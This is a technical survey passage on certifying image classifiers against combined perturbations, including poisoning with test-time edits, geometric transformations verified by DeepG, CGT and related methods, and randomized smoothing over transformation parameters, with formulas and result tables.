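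In the simplest case, the sampling is with replacement and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If m of the n training examples are poisoned, the number s that end up in a sample follows a binomial distribution. A sample with s poisoned examples and an altered test input moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most √(sε_f² + ε_te²). With total variation, the f-divergence that measures the largest possible change in any probability, no class's share of the vote can change by more than

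τ = Σₛ P(s) · [2Φ(√(sε_f² + ε_te²) / 2σ) − 1].

The winner's share can fall by τ while the runner-up's rises by τ, so a lead above 2τ is safe. For samples of 100 examples, 1% poisoning and σ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Change per training example | Change to the test input | Largest change in a vote share | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
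| Unlimited | 0 | 0.63 | 1.27 |

A classifier with a lead of 0.85 is certified for the budgets in the first two rows, and no lead is large enough to certify the last two. Rose and Oprea get tighter results from other f-divergences, but the budgets interact in the same way.

On MNIST, when each example could change by at most 1 in ℓ2 norm, the method certified robustness to a much larger share of poisoned data than sampling alone. At a limit of 2, this advantage almost disappeared. In a backdoor test on the digits 1 and 7, with both changes limited to 1, the method still certified over 45% of the test images when 2% of the training data was poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but trains on the full dataset, gave no useful certificates above 0.5% poisoning. The method needs a lot of computation because it trains 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

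Threat models for text can also have several budgets. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) describes a threat model as a list of edits and the number of times an attacker may apply each, such as two character swaps and one synonym substitution. Its training method computes symbolic bounds for some of the edits and searches through the others. *Text-CRS* (2023) is designed to certify robustness for pairs of budgets. It splits an edit into a reordering of word positions and a change to the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Deleting a word, for example, replaces its embedding with a blank and rearranges the positions. The method uses noise suited to each kind of edit, and its guarantee covers the two changes together.

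### When two limits bind the same change

A second limit in a threat model doesn't make the attacker stronger if both limits apply to the same perturbation. The attacker has to satisfy both, so the perturbation set shrinks to the intersection of the two sets. Suppose the attacker on the linear classifier may change the four inputs by a total of at most 1 and each input by at most 0.5. The best attack changes the input with weight 3 by 0.5 and one other input by 0.5, which lowers the score by 2. Under either limit alone, the best attack would lower it by 3.

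Two of Rose and Oprea's limits work this way, one on the number of altered training examples and one on the change to each. Their budget for the test input lets the attacker alter that input as well. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) use such a dual constraint for classifiers that learn from only a few labelled images. An attacker may alter at most T of these images, and each by at most 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm.

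The LeFCert method builds on CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space. It compares the test image with ten labelled images per class and with the class's name. For each class, it discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. If it discards four at each end, only the middle two remain, and an attacker who can change each image by any amount can control one of those two by altering five images.

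Limiting the size of each change helps only if a small change to an image cannot move its embedding far. The variant LeFCert-L ensures this by averaging the embedding over Gaussian noise. With noise of standard deviation 1, a change of 0.1 to the image moves the averaged embedding, and hence changes any distance to it, by at most 0.08. This bound holds for the exact average, which the experiments approximate with 1,000 noisy copies. Another variant, LeFCert-LD, also denoises each copy with a diffusion model, which recovers much of the lost accuracy.

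On Tiered-ImageNet, with five classes, the certified accuracies were:

| Altered images T | LeFCert, unlimited change | LeFCert-LD, change of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 96% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 74% |
| 5 | 0% | 62% |
| 7 | 0% | 48% |
| 9 | 0% | 28% |

Part of the improvement that Lai and colleagues present at T = 7, from zero for all earlier methods to 48%, comes from assuming a weaker attacker. The earlier methods, like plain LeFCert, certify against an attacker who can replace the seven images entirely. The test also used only 50 images. With up to three altered images, plain LeFCert is the better choice even when the attacker is limited to small changes, since its certificates cover those changes too.

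## Certifying combined transformations by bounding pixel values

Composite attacks like those of Hsiung and colleagues draw on continuous ranges of angles, scales and brightness levels, so nobody can test every image the attacker could make. A deterministic certifier encloses all these images in a region by bounding each pixel value from below and above, then passes the region to a network verifier. If the verifier proves that the network gives the same answer for every image in the region, the certificate holds with certainty, unlike certificates based on random sampling.

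The region must be tight because a loose one contains many images that no transformation can produce, and verification fails if the network misclassifies any of them. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which keeps the region small by fitting bounds to the whole composition of transformations at once.

### One pixel under a small rotation

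Suppose the attacker may scale, rotate and shear an image and then change its contrast and brightness. The value of each pixel in the new image comes from three steps:

1. Run the spatial transformations backwards to find the source point, the place in the original image that lands on this pixel.
2. The source point usually falls between pixels, so take a weighted average of the four pixels around it, with more weight on the closer ones. This is bilinear interpolation.
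3. Multiply the result by the contrast factor and add the brightness shift.

The spatial transformations combine into a single change of coordinates, so the image is interpolated only once. An attacker who rotated an image, saved it and then scaled the saved copy would interpolate twice, and the certificate would not automatically cover the result.

If an attacker rotates the image by an angle φ between 0° and 8°, the source point for a pixel ten columns to the right of the image's centre moves almost straight up by 10 sin φ pixels, or about 0.17 pixels per degree. In this example, the original image is black (0) at this pixel and white (1) at the two pixels above it. The next column to the left has the same values, so the slight sideways movement has no effect. The new pixel value is then 10 sin φ until the source point reaches the first white pixel, at about 5.7°, and 1 after that.

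Interval bounds would only tell the verifier that the value lies between 0 and 1. DeepG finds bounds that depend on the angle:

1. Sample some angles. At 0°, 2°, 6° and 8°, the pixel values are 0, 0.349, 1 and 1.
2. Use linear programming to find the line that stays below all the samples but is as close to them as possible on average, and a similar line above them. Here the lines are 0.125φ and 0.023 + 0.163φ, with φ in degrees.
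3. Look for errors between the samples. At 5.7° the upper line gives about 0.96, but the true value is 1. DeepG finds the largest such error to within a chosen tolerance.
4. Shift the line by that error plus the tolerance. With a negligible tolerance, the upper bound becomes 0.066 + 0.163φ. The lower line is already correct.

Step 3 uses Lipschitz optimization, which can cover infinitely many angles because the error changes only at a limited rate. In the example, the error changes by at most 0.163 per degree, so checking the middle of an interval 0.1° wide gives the error throughout that interval to within 0.01. DeepG starts with wide intervals and repeatedly splits those that could still contain the largest error.

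The corrected lines are 0.22 apart on average, compared with 1 for the interval bounds. They also let the verifier use the fact that every pixel has turned by the same angle. Interval bounds would allow one pixel to take its value at 0° while its neighbour took its value at 8°.

The method needs few samples, but the share of images it certifies depends heavily on the tolerance. For rotations of ±2° combined with scaling of ±5%, Balunović and colleagues used 100 samples and certified 54.8% of the images with a tolerance of 0.1 and 96.5% with 0.01. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised this only to 98.2%, while the time to compute the bounds rose from 1.2 to 46 seconds.

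### Adding pixel noise

Write κ for the transformation parameters, and suppose a transformed pixel lies between l(κ) and u(κ). If the attacker then adds ℓ∞ noise of size ε, the pixel lies between

l(κ) − ε and u(κ) + ε.

A verifier that succeeds on this wider region has certified robustness to any allowed transformation followed by any allowed noise pattern. With ε = 2/255 ≈ 0.008, the bounds in the example become 0.125φ − 0.008 and 0.074 + 0.163φ.

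For spatial transformations, the same region also covers an attacker who adds the noise before the transformation. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so it can't change by more than the largest change among them. But a contrast factor applied after the noise multiplies the noise too, so if the largest allowed factor is above 1, the bounds must widen by ε times that factor.

### Why each added transformation loosens the bounds

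The method that preceded DeepG pushed intervals through the transformation one operation at a time. As with IBP inside a network, the bounds got looser with each operation. On MNIST images shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, this method certified none of them, while DeepG certified 77.0%.

DeepG avoids this accumulation, but its bounds also loosen as the number of parameters grows. The bounds for one parameter are lines around a curve, while those for several are flat surfaces around a curved one and have to allow for interactions between the parameters. Suppose the rotated pixel value v were exactly linear in the angle and ranged from 0 to 1. DeepG's bounds for rotation alone would then have no gap. If the attacker may also multiply v by a contrast factor between 0.95 and 1.05, the product is no longer linear in the parameters, and any linear lower and upper bounds must be at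 least 0.05 apart on average.

Spatial transformations also interact. Under rotation alone, the source point moves along an arc. Adding scaling lets it reach anywhere in a small patch, which may cross more of the grid lines where the slope of the pixel value changes abruptly.

### The cost of splitting

Dividing the parameter range into pieces and certifying each piece separately makes the bounds tighter. In the example, splitting the range at 4° reduces the average gap from 0.22 to about 0.08, because the value is almost linear over the first half. The certificate covers the whole range if every piece passes.

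Splitting the range of each of d parameters into k intervals produces k^d pieces. With ten intervals per parameter, rotation alone needs ten pieces, but a combination of scaling, rotation, shearing, contrast and brightness needs 100,000. At one second per piece, the time per image grows from ten seconds to about 28 hours.

Splitting is impractical for pixel noise, which has a separate parameter for every pixel value. Halving each noise range on a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2^3072 pieces. Only the transformation range is split, so as its pieces shrink, the gap between the bounds approaches 2ε instead of zero. The verifier must handle the remaining noise without help from splitting.

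### What DeepG certified

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on networks with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. They trained these networks on randomly transformed images and also adversarially against pixel noise, because the slack in the pixel bounds acts like noise. For MNIST translations of up to two pixels, DeepG certified 12.0% of correctly classified images with ordinary training, 46.5% with random translations alone, 20.2% with adversarial training alone, and 77.0% with both.

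Some of DeepG's failures to certify are due to loose bounds. With scaling of ±5%, rotation of ±5°, contrast changes of ±5% and brightness changes of ±0.01, it certified only 34.0% of the MNIST images, yet an attack that tried 100 random combinations on each image found no errors. The attack is weak, but the gap is very large. With five parameters but narrower ranges, DeepG certified 72.0%, so the width of the ranges can matter more than the number of parameters.

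The verifier takes most of the time on large networks. For a residual network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of ±2°, the verifier ran for 528 seconds per image, while computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds. The verifier certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images with DeepG's bounds and 1.3% with interval bounds.

### Certified geometric training

DeepG is too slow to use inside a training loop. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, went back to interval bounds, which are looser but quick to compute, and trained the network to cope with them. Their method, certified geometric training (CGT), handles each training image as follows:

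1. Pick a random setting θ of the transformation parameters within the full range.
2. Compute the ordinary loss on the image transformed by θ.
3. Compute interval bounds on every pixel for all settings within a small distance ν of θ.
4. Push these bounds through the network with IBP to get an upper bound on the loss.
5. Train on a weighted average of the two losses.

Like SABR, CGT trains on only a small part of the range at each step, but it picks the part at random instead of searching for the most harmful one. Over many steps, these parts cover the whole range. They also match the pieces the verifier later checks one by one.

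The fast geometric verifier (FGV) computes the interval bounds for both training and certification. It is fast because the source points and interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size, but not on the image's contents, so FGV computes them once for a whole batch of images. Each new pixel depends on only a few old ones, so typically more than 99% of the weights are zero. FGV stores only the nonzero weights and processes all the pixels in parallel on a graphics processor.

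The table compares the two approaches on combined transformations. Its figures are shares of all test images, including misclassified ones:

| Data and ranges | DeepG, certified | DeepG, seconds per image | CGT and FGV, certified | CGT and FGV, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 77.0% | 368 | 89.8% | 0.009 |
| MNIST: scale ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 34.0% | 155 | 92.6% | 0.005 |
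| MNIST: shear ±2%, rotation ±2°, scale ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 72.0% | 72 | 96.3% | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 39.0% | 19 | 51.0% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10: scale ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 43.0% | 163 | 42.3% | 2.7 |

The networks have the same architectures but were trained differently, and DeepG's figures come from 100 images, while FGV's come from 10,000. On the 100 images that DeepG used, CGT reached 49% in the last row. The improvement on MNIST came with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which stayed above 99%. This is a much better trade-off than certified training for norm balls usually gives, but the ranges are small, and a digit rotated by 5° still looks much like other digits in the training data.

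FGV depends on the network having been trained with CGT. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) ran FGV on a CIFAR-10 network trained without CGT, for rotations of ±10°. Its certified accuracy stopped rising at 23%, even when it split the rotation range into pieces of 0.000002° and took 443 seconds per image. A method with linear bounds certified 65% in 1.9 seconds.

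CGT also scales to larger images, with one transformation at a time. On Tiny ImageNet, a wide residual network had certificates for 17.4% of the images under rotations of ±5° and a clean accuracy of 32.2%. Yang, Laurel and colleagues also trained a driving model that predicts a steering angle from a road image of 66 × 200 pixels. For rotations of ±2°, FGV could not rule out any steering angle within ±90° for an ordinarily trained model. For the CGT model, the certified range was 5.4° wide on average. On unaltered images, the CGT model had an average error of 5.4°, compared with 6.1° for the ordinarily trained model. Dropout, a standard method against overfitting, reduced the error further, to 4.9°.

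### Piecewise linear bounds

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, instead made DeepG's bounds tighter. They use several lines for each bound. The pixel value must lie above all the lower lines and below all the upper ones:

max(l₁(κ), …, l_q(κ)) ≤ pixel value ≤ min(u₁(κ), …, u_q(κ)).

To find the lines, they divide the parameter range into q parts and fit one line closely to the samples in each part, while requiring it to bound the samples in the whole range. They then correct the lines using Lipschitz optimization, as in DeepG. Their experiments use q = 2.

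In the rotation example, two upper lines are enough to follow the true curve almost exactly. One rises at 0.1745 per degree and the other is constant at 1. The lower bound doesn't improve, because the region must stay convex and the straight line from the first value to the last is already the best convex lower bound. The average gap falls from 0.22 to 0.14. Splitting the range in two reduces it further, to 0.08, but requires a separate verifier run for each piece, while piecewise bounds require only one run for the whole range.

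Without splitting, the second line raised the share of certified images for a small convolutional network on MNIST from 20% to 48% for rotation and from 18% to 50% for shearing. However, a run took more than 17 minutes on average.

Batten and colleagues tested one composition, rotation of ±2° with shear of ±2% on CIFAR-10, and split each range in half to give four pieces. They certified 66.0% of the correctly classified images in 205 seconds each, compared with 54.2% for DeepG. Most of this gain came from a more precise verifier, since the same verifier reached 65.0% with a single line per bound. The network classifies 68.5% of images correctly, so 66.0% corresponds to about 45% of all images. CGT certified 51.0% of all images for the same ranges in a quarter of a second. CGT is therefore the better choice when the network can be retrained, and piecewise bounds are more useful for an existing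 network.

### Faster linear bounds

Super-DeepG, the method of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, computes DeepG's linear bounds on a graphics processor. The best bounding line for a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so Super-DeepG tries each sample and calculates the best slope directly, without linear programming. It also replaces the step-by-step search for errors with a fixed grid of angles that it can check in parallel.

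For MNIST rotations of ±30° in pieces of 1°, this reduced the time per image from 211 to 0.40 seconds, while the share certified stayed at 98%. Some of the speedup is due to hardware, because the older program ran on an ordinary processor. With pieces of 6°, Super-DeepG certified 86% and Batten and colleagues' method 91%, so at this speed finer splitting is better than more elaborate bounds.

Tighter bounds are worth more as the number of transformation parameters grows, because the number of pieces to check multiplies with each parameter. On a CGT network for CIFAR-10 and rotations of ±10°, FGV needed 100,000 pieces to certify 63% of the images, while Super-DeepG needed 1,600, but both took about a second. If a second parameter needed equally fine pieces, FGV would have to check ten billion and Super-DeepG 2.6 million, so FGV may no longer be as fast for combined transformations.

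Super-DeepG's mathematics covers compositions, but its published tests use one transformation at a time. On Tiny ImageNet, using a network without geometric training, it certified 18% of the images for rotations of ±5°, taking 3.7 seconds per image. For combinations of several spatial transformations, the largest deterministic results still appear to be on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of tens of thousands of neurons and ranges of a few degrees or per cent.

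### Camera motion

When a camera moves, the image of a flat object such as a road sign changes perspective in ways that rotation, scaling and shearing cannot reproduce. Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, proposed a deterministic method for such changes. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, later derived an explicit formula for the source point from the camera's position and angle. The formula divides by scene depth, so they had to work out new limits on how fast a pixel value can change. The rest of their method follows that of Batten and colleagues.

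They varied one of the camera's six position and angle parameters at a time, on 100 images per dataset:

| Change in the camera | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll is an ordinary image rotation, which training often includes, whereas pitch and yaw change the perspective. Widening the range of angles also sharply lowers certified robustness, which for yaw on MNIST fell from 76% at 1° to zero at 10°. The zeros for traffic signs don't prove that every sign is vulnerable, because 178 verification runs on that dataset timed out and the region contains images that no camera movement produces.

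Durand and colleagues also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. It was certified on 16% of the test images when the camera could move by 10 cm, and on 1% when it could turn by 1°. The network was not trained for robustness, so these figures reflect current practice more than what certified training could achieve.

### Blur and blur with noise

Some kinds of blur are easier to bound than a rotation. A blurred pixel is a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights given by a small grid called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, describe camera shake, box blur and sharpening by kernels whose weights are linear in the strength of the effect. For a fixed image, each pixel value is therefore exactly linear in the strength, and bounding it requires no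 sampling or correction.

A realistic camera model may not have such a simple form. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, deals with a manufacturer's blur function that current verifiers can't handle directly. The function has four parameters, which are two offsets, the amount of blur and the intensity of the target. The researchers trained a second network to imitate this function, placed it in front of the detector and verified the two together. They consider the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Strictly, though, the certificate covers only the imitated blur. To cover the real one, they would have to prove a limit on the error and widen the pixel bounds by that amount, just as for pixel noise.

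VeriDou, a framework from *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), certifies blur and pixel noise together. In tests with motion blur at various angles, it proved 156 to 185 cases safe under restricted blur alone, but only 53 to 126 when the attacker could also add pixel noise.

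## Certifying combined transformations by random sampling

Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks and images than the deterministic certifiers for combined transformations, but its usual pixel noise doesn't help against large image changes. Brightening every value of an ImageNet photograph by 0.4 is an ℓ2 change of 0.4 × √150,528 ≈ 155. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would take noise with a standard deviation of about 41, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Smoothing can instead randomize the transformation.

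### Noise on the parameter

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proved a version of the Gaussian theorem for transformations whose parameters add when applied in sequence. Brightening is the simplest case, since raising an image's brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it once by 0.3. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over brightness shifts drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

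If an attacker has already raised the brightness by b, the shifts that reach the network are centred on b instead of on zero. This is the same displacement of a Gaussian cloud that Cohen and colleagues analysed for pixels, but in one dimension. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

|b| < σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is the winning label's share of the vote. With σ = 0.4, certifying every shift within ±0.4 requires only p above Φ(1) = 0.84. The radius is in units of brightness, so the number of pixels does not enter.

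### Resolvable transformations

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), the framework of Li and colleagues, extends this to parameters that combine in other ways. They call a transformation φ resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with some other parameter:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)).

The function γ_α, which gives the new parameter, must be smooth and one-to-one and have an invertible derivative. These conditions ensure that it turns the classifier's noise distribution into another distribution with a density, and the certificate compares the two. If γ_α(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive.

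Gaussian blur is additive in the square of its radius, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5. A blur cannot be negative, so the defender can use one-sided noise. Li and colleagues got the largest radii from exponential noise. Exponential noise with mean m certifies squared blur radii up to −m·log(2(1 − p)), or 39 for m = 10 and p = 0.99.

Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write the change as e^k(x + b), which adds b to each pixel and then multiplies by the contrast factor e^k. Two such changes in a row give

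e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + b₂e^(−k₁)).

After a contrast factor of 1.25, a further brightness change of 0.1 counts as only 0.08.

Blur, translation, brightness and contrast remain resolvable when an attacker combines all four. A blurred pixel is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so changing the brightness or contrast before the blur has the same effect as changing it afterwards. Translation moves pixels without changing their values. Blur, translation and the brightness-contrast step therefore give the same result in any order, so if someone applies the whole combination twice, one can merge the two blurs, the two translations and the two brightness-contrast steps. Only the order of brightness and contrast matters, and multiplying pixel values by e^k to change the contrast, then shifting the brightness by b, is the same as shifting by b/e^k first and then multiplying by e^k.

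### The elliptical condition for brightness and contrast

Suppose the classifier draws k with standard deviation σ and b with standard deviation τ. If an attacker has already multiplied the contrast by e^k, the brightness noise acts on the original image as if its standard deviation were e^(−k)τ. The share p, measured with the original noise, has to be converted into a lower bound for this altered noise:

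p̃ = 2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1 if k ≤ 0,
p̃ = 2 − 2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)) if k > 0.

Taking 1 − p̃ as the bound on all other labels, Lemma 3 of Li and colleagues certifies the attack (k, b) if

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

Apart from the factor e^(−k) and the dependence of p̃ on k, the safe pairs fill an ellipse, so a large change in one parameter leaves less room for the other. For σ = τ = 0.4:

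| Attack | Left side | Right side, p = 0.9 | Right side, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only, b = 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Contrast only, k = 0.4 (factor 1.49) | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.17 |
| Both | 1.80 | 1.04 | 2.17 |

When the predicted class gets 90% of the vote, each change can be certified on its own, but certifying the combination requires a larger share, such as 99%.

A threat model usually allows a rectangle of values, such as every k and b within ±0.4. Li and colleagues certify the whole rectangle with a slightly stricter condition, which they need to check only at the two corners where b is largest. At p = 0.99, the corner with lowered contrast just fails, at 1.41 against a limit of 1.38, but p = 0.992 is enough for it to pass.

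Adding translation puts one more squared term under the root. Blur works differently because of its exponential noise. If S is the extended root, B the squared blur radius and m the mean of the blur noise, the condition becomes

p̃ > 1 − e^(−B/m) · (1 − Φ(S)).

If the attacker chooses k = 0.2, b = 0.2 and a shift of 10 pixels, then S is about 0.93 with the noise that Li and colleagues used for this combination on ImageNet. Without blur, p̃ must exceed 0.82. A squared blur radius of 10 raises this threshold to 0.976.

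### Why rotation and scaling do not compose

A rotated image has to be resampled onto the pixel grid, and each resampling blurs it a little. For example, take a row of pixels with one white pixel, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Moving the row half a pixel to the right by interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Moving it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, which differs from the original by 0.61 in ℓ2 norm. Similarly, rotating an image by 15° twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30°. Scaling has the same problem, so neither transformation is resolvable.

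Fischer and colleagues solved this by nesting two smoothed classifiers. The outer one votes over random angles, and the inner one labels each rotated image by voting over copies with Gaussian pixel noise. Let E be a bound on the ℓ2 difference between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. If the inner classifier's certified radius is at least E, it gives both versions the same label, so the outer classifier's theorem applies as if rotations composed. When E may fail for a small share ρ of the random angles, they subtract ρ from p.

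Interpolation also makes it harder to establish which image a certificate covers. An ℓ2 certificate at a received image also covers the original, since distance is the same in both directions. But if the received image has been rotated, rotating it back does not exactly recover the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish between distributional and individual guarantees. A distributional guarantee is computed on clean test images and expected to hold at the same rate for new ones. An individual guarantee is for an incoming image that may already be altered. To provide it, they bound all the originals that could have produced that image, which takes much more computation. They report certificates for rotations of ±30° on half of the inputs from Restricted ImageNet, an easier version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

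### Covering all angles with a chain of balls

TSS needs no random angles for rotation. As the angle changes, the rotated versions of an image trace out a curve in the space of all images, and Li and colleagues cover this curve with ℓ2 balls:

1. Rotate the clean image by N evenly spaced angles from the range.
2. Smooth the classifier with Gaussian pixel noise and compute its certified ℓ2 radius at each of the N images. All of them must get the same label. Call the smallest radius R.
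3. Find an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N samples.
4. If M is below R, every rotated image lies inside a certified ball, and the certificate holds for the whole range.

TSS calls rotation and scaling differentially resolvable, meaning that a resolvable transformation can turn the image at one parameter into the image at another. Here that transformation adds the difference between the two images. DeepG instead encloses all the rotated images in one region.

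Step 3 concerns infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues place a second, finer set of angles between each pair of neighbours, measure the distances there, and use a Lipschitz constant to bound the distances at the angles in between. For rotation, this constant grows with each pixel's distance from the centre, since outer pixels move further per degree, and with the brightness differences along the pixel's path. The network only classifies images rotated by the coarse angles. With 556 coarse angles and 200 fine ones per gap on CIFAR-10, that means 556 images instead of about 111,000, and computing M takes less than two seconds. M depends only on the image, so one can reuse it for other networks.

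### What is left over for pixel noise

The chain of balls also covers pixel noise that an attacker adds after the rotation. Suppose the noise has ℓ2 size r. The rotated image is within M of one of the samples, so by the triangle inequality the noisy rotated image is within M + r of it. The certificate still holds if M + r is below R, which leaves a budget for noise of

r < R − M.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 at the least certain angle, R is 1.16. If M is 0.8, the leftover radius is about 0.36. Using more angles would increase this radius. If doubling the number of angles halves M to 0.4 and R stays the same, the leftover radius becomes 0.76, but this takes roughly twice as many samples.

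Brightness fits into the same scheme. The classifier adds a random brightness shift with standard deviation σ_b to its pixel noise, and for brightness changes up to b₀ the condition becomes

R > √((M + r)² + (σb₀/σ_b)²).

In the same example with σ_b = b₀ = 0.2, the remaining noise budget falls from 0.36 to 0.25. This brightness change has an ℓ2 norm of 78 on ImageNet, but it uses only 0.11 of the budget because the classifier has separate noise for brightness.

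It matters whether the attacker adds noise before or after scaling. Interpolation is linear, so transforming a noisy image gives the transformed clean image plus the transformed noise. Enlarging the image by 30% spreads the noise over more pixels and can make it about 1.3 times as large in ℓ2. A leftover of 0.36 after scaling therefore covers noise of about 0.28 added before scaling.

### What TSS certified

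The table gives certified accuracies on 500 test images per dataset, with the attacker's limits in brackets. The last two rows have the same limits as the two above them, plus ℓ2 noise of size 0.05.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (squared radius) | 90.6% (36) | 63.6% (16) | 51.6% (36) |
| Translation (pixels) | 99.6% (8) | 80.8% (20) | 50.0% (100) |
| Brightness | 98.2% (±0.5) | 87.0% (±0.4) | 70.0% (±0.4) |
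| Contrast and brightness | 97.6% (±50%, ±0.5) | 82.4% (±40%, ±0.4) | 61.4% (±40%, ±0.4) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |
| Rotation and brightness | 97.0% (±50°, ±0.2) | 61.4% (±30°, ±0.2) | 26.8% (±30°, ±0.2) |
| Scaling and brightness | 96.6% (±50%, ±0.5) | 54.2% (±30%, ±0.3) | 23.4% (±30%, ±0.3) |
| Rotation, brightness and ℓ2 noise | 96.6% | 55.2% | 26.6% |
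| Scaling, brightness and ℓ2 noise | 96.4% | 51.2% | 22.6% |

The 30.4% result for rotations on ImageNet dates from 2021, when Li and colleagues became the first to certify a substantial share of standard ImageNet photographs against every rotation in a range, rather than only randomly chosen rotations.

For the combination of blur, translation, contrast and brightness, TSS achieved a certified accuracy of 90.2% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet limits were a squared blur radius of 10, shifts of 10 pixels, and 20% for contrast and brightness, all much narrower than for the single transformations. The ImageNet network's accuracy under attack was 47.4%, so the strictness of the certification condition may account for up to 15 points of the gap between the two accuracies.

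Adding brightness to rotation lowers certified accuracy by only 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adding an ℓ2 attack as well lowers it by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 points, or a single image, on ImageNet. The leftover radius explains the difference. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used pixel noise of 0.05 for rotation, and with at most 10,000 noisy copies per angle, the radius R cannot exceed 0.16, so an ℓ2 attack of size 0.05 uses almost a third of it. On ImageNet, the pixel noise was 0.5 and R can reach 1.6.

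The noise in these combinations is very weak, however. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, an attacker can change one pixel value by 13 levels out of 255, or every value in an ImageNet photograph by 0.03 levels. Most work on ℓ2 certificates considers radii at least five times as large. These results show that the composition can be certified, but not that the networks resist a rotation combined with pixel noise of the usual strength.

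On clean ImageNet photographs, the brightness network, which needs no pixel noise, had an accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network and only 46.2% for the rotation network. Raising the rotation network's noise further to 1.0 lowered its clean accuracy to 32.2% and its certified accuracy to 20.0%.

Under attacks that used scaling alone, the undefended network was more accurate than the TSS network (49.8% versus 36.4%). When the attacks combined scaling, brightness and ℓ2 noise, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 4.8%, while the TSS network's was 35.6%.

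### Edges, clipping and confidence

Some of the algebra holds only if a transformation loses no information. Translation with reflection padding, which fills the gap at the edge with a mirror image, is not strictly additive, although Li and colleagues treat it as if it were. Moving the row 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right gives 1, 1, 2, 3, and moving it back gives 1, 2, 3, 3, because the 4 was lost. Translation is exactly additive if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. With true reflection, a proof would need an extra bound for the edge pixels. Black padding is not additive either, but an image has only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so a certifier can test them all.

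For rotation, Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest centred circle, which removes about 21% of a square image. The certificate applies to a classifier that masks every input this way.

Their brightness and contrast certificates also assume that pixel values may leave the range from 0 to 1. Brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.4 and then darkening it by the same amount restores 0.9 only if the intermediate value of 1.3 is kept. An ordinary image file would clip that value to 1, and the pixel would end up at 0.6. Blur has a similar but smaller problem, because the proof that squared blur radii add up uses a continuous Gaussian, while programs use a sampled and truncated one, for which this holds only approximately.

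Li and colleagues set the chance of a wrong certificate at 0.1% per image. Testing hundreds of angles does not multiply this chance. A false certificate requires at least one angle whose true radius is not above M, and that angle has to pass its own test by luck, which happens with a probability of at most 0.1%. To save time, TSS draws noisy copies in batches and stops as soon as the estimated radius exceeds M. Each check is another chance to pass by luck, so the individual checks need a stricter threshold to keep the total at 0.1%.

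The rotation and scaling certificates are distributional in Fischer and colleagues' sense, because they start from the clean image, which a deployed system does not have.

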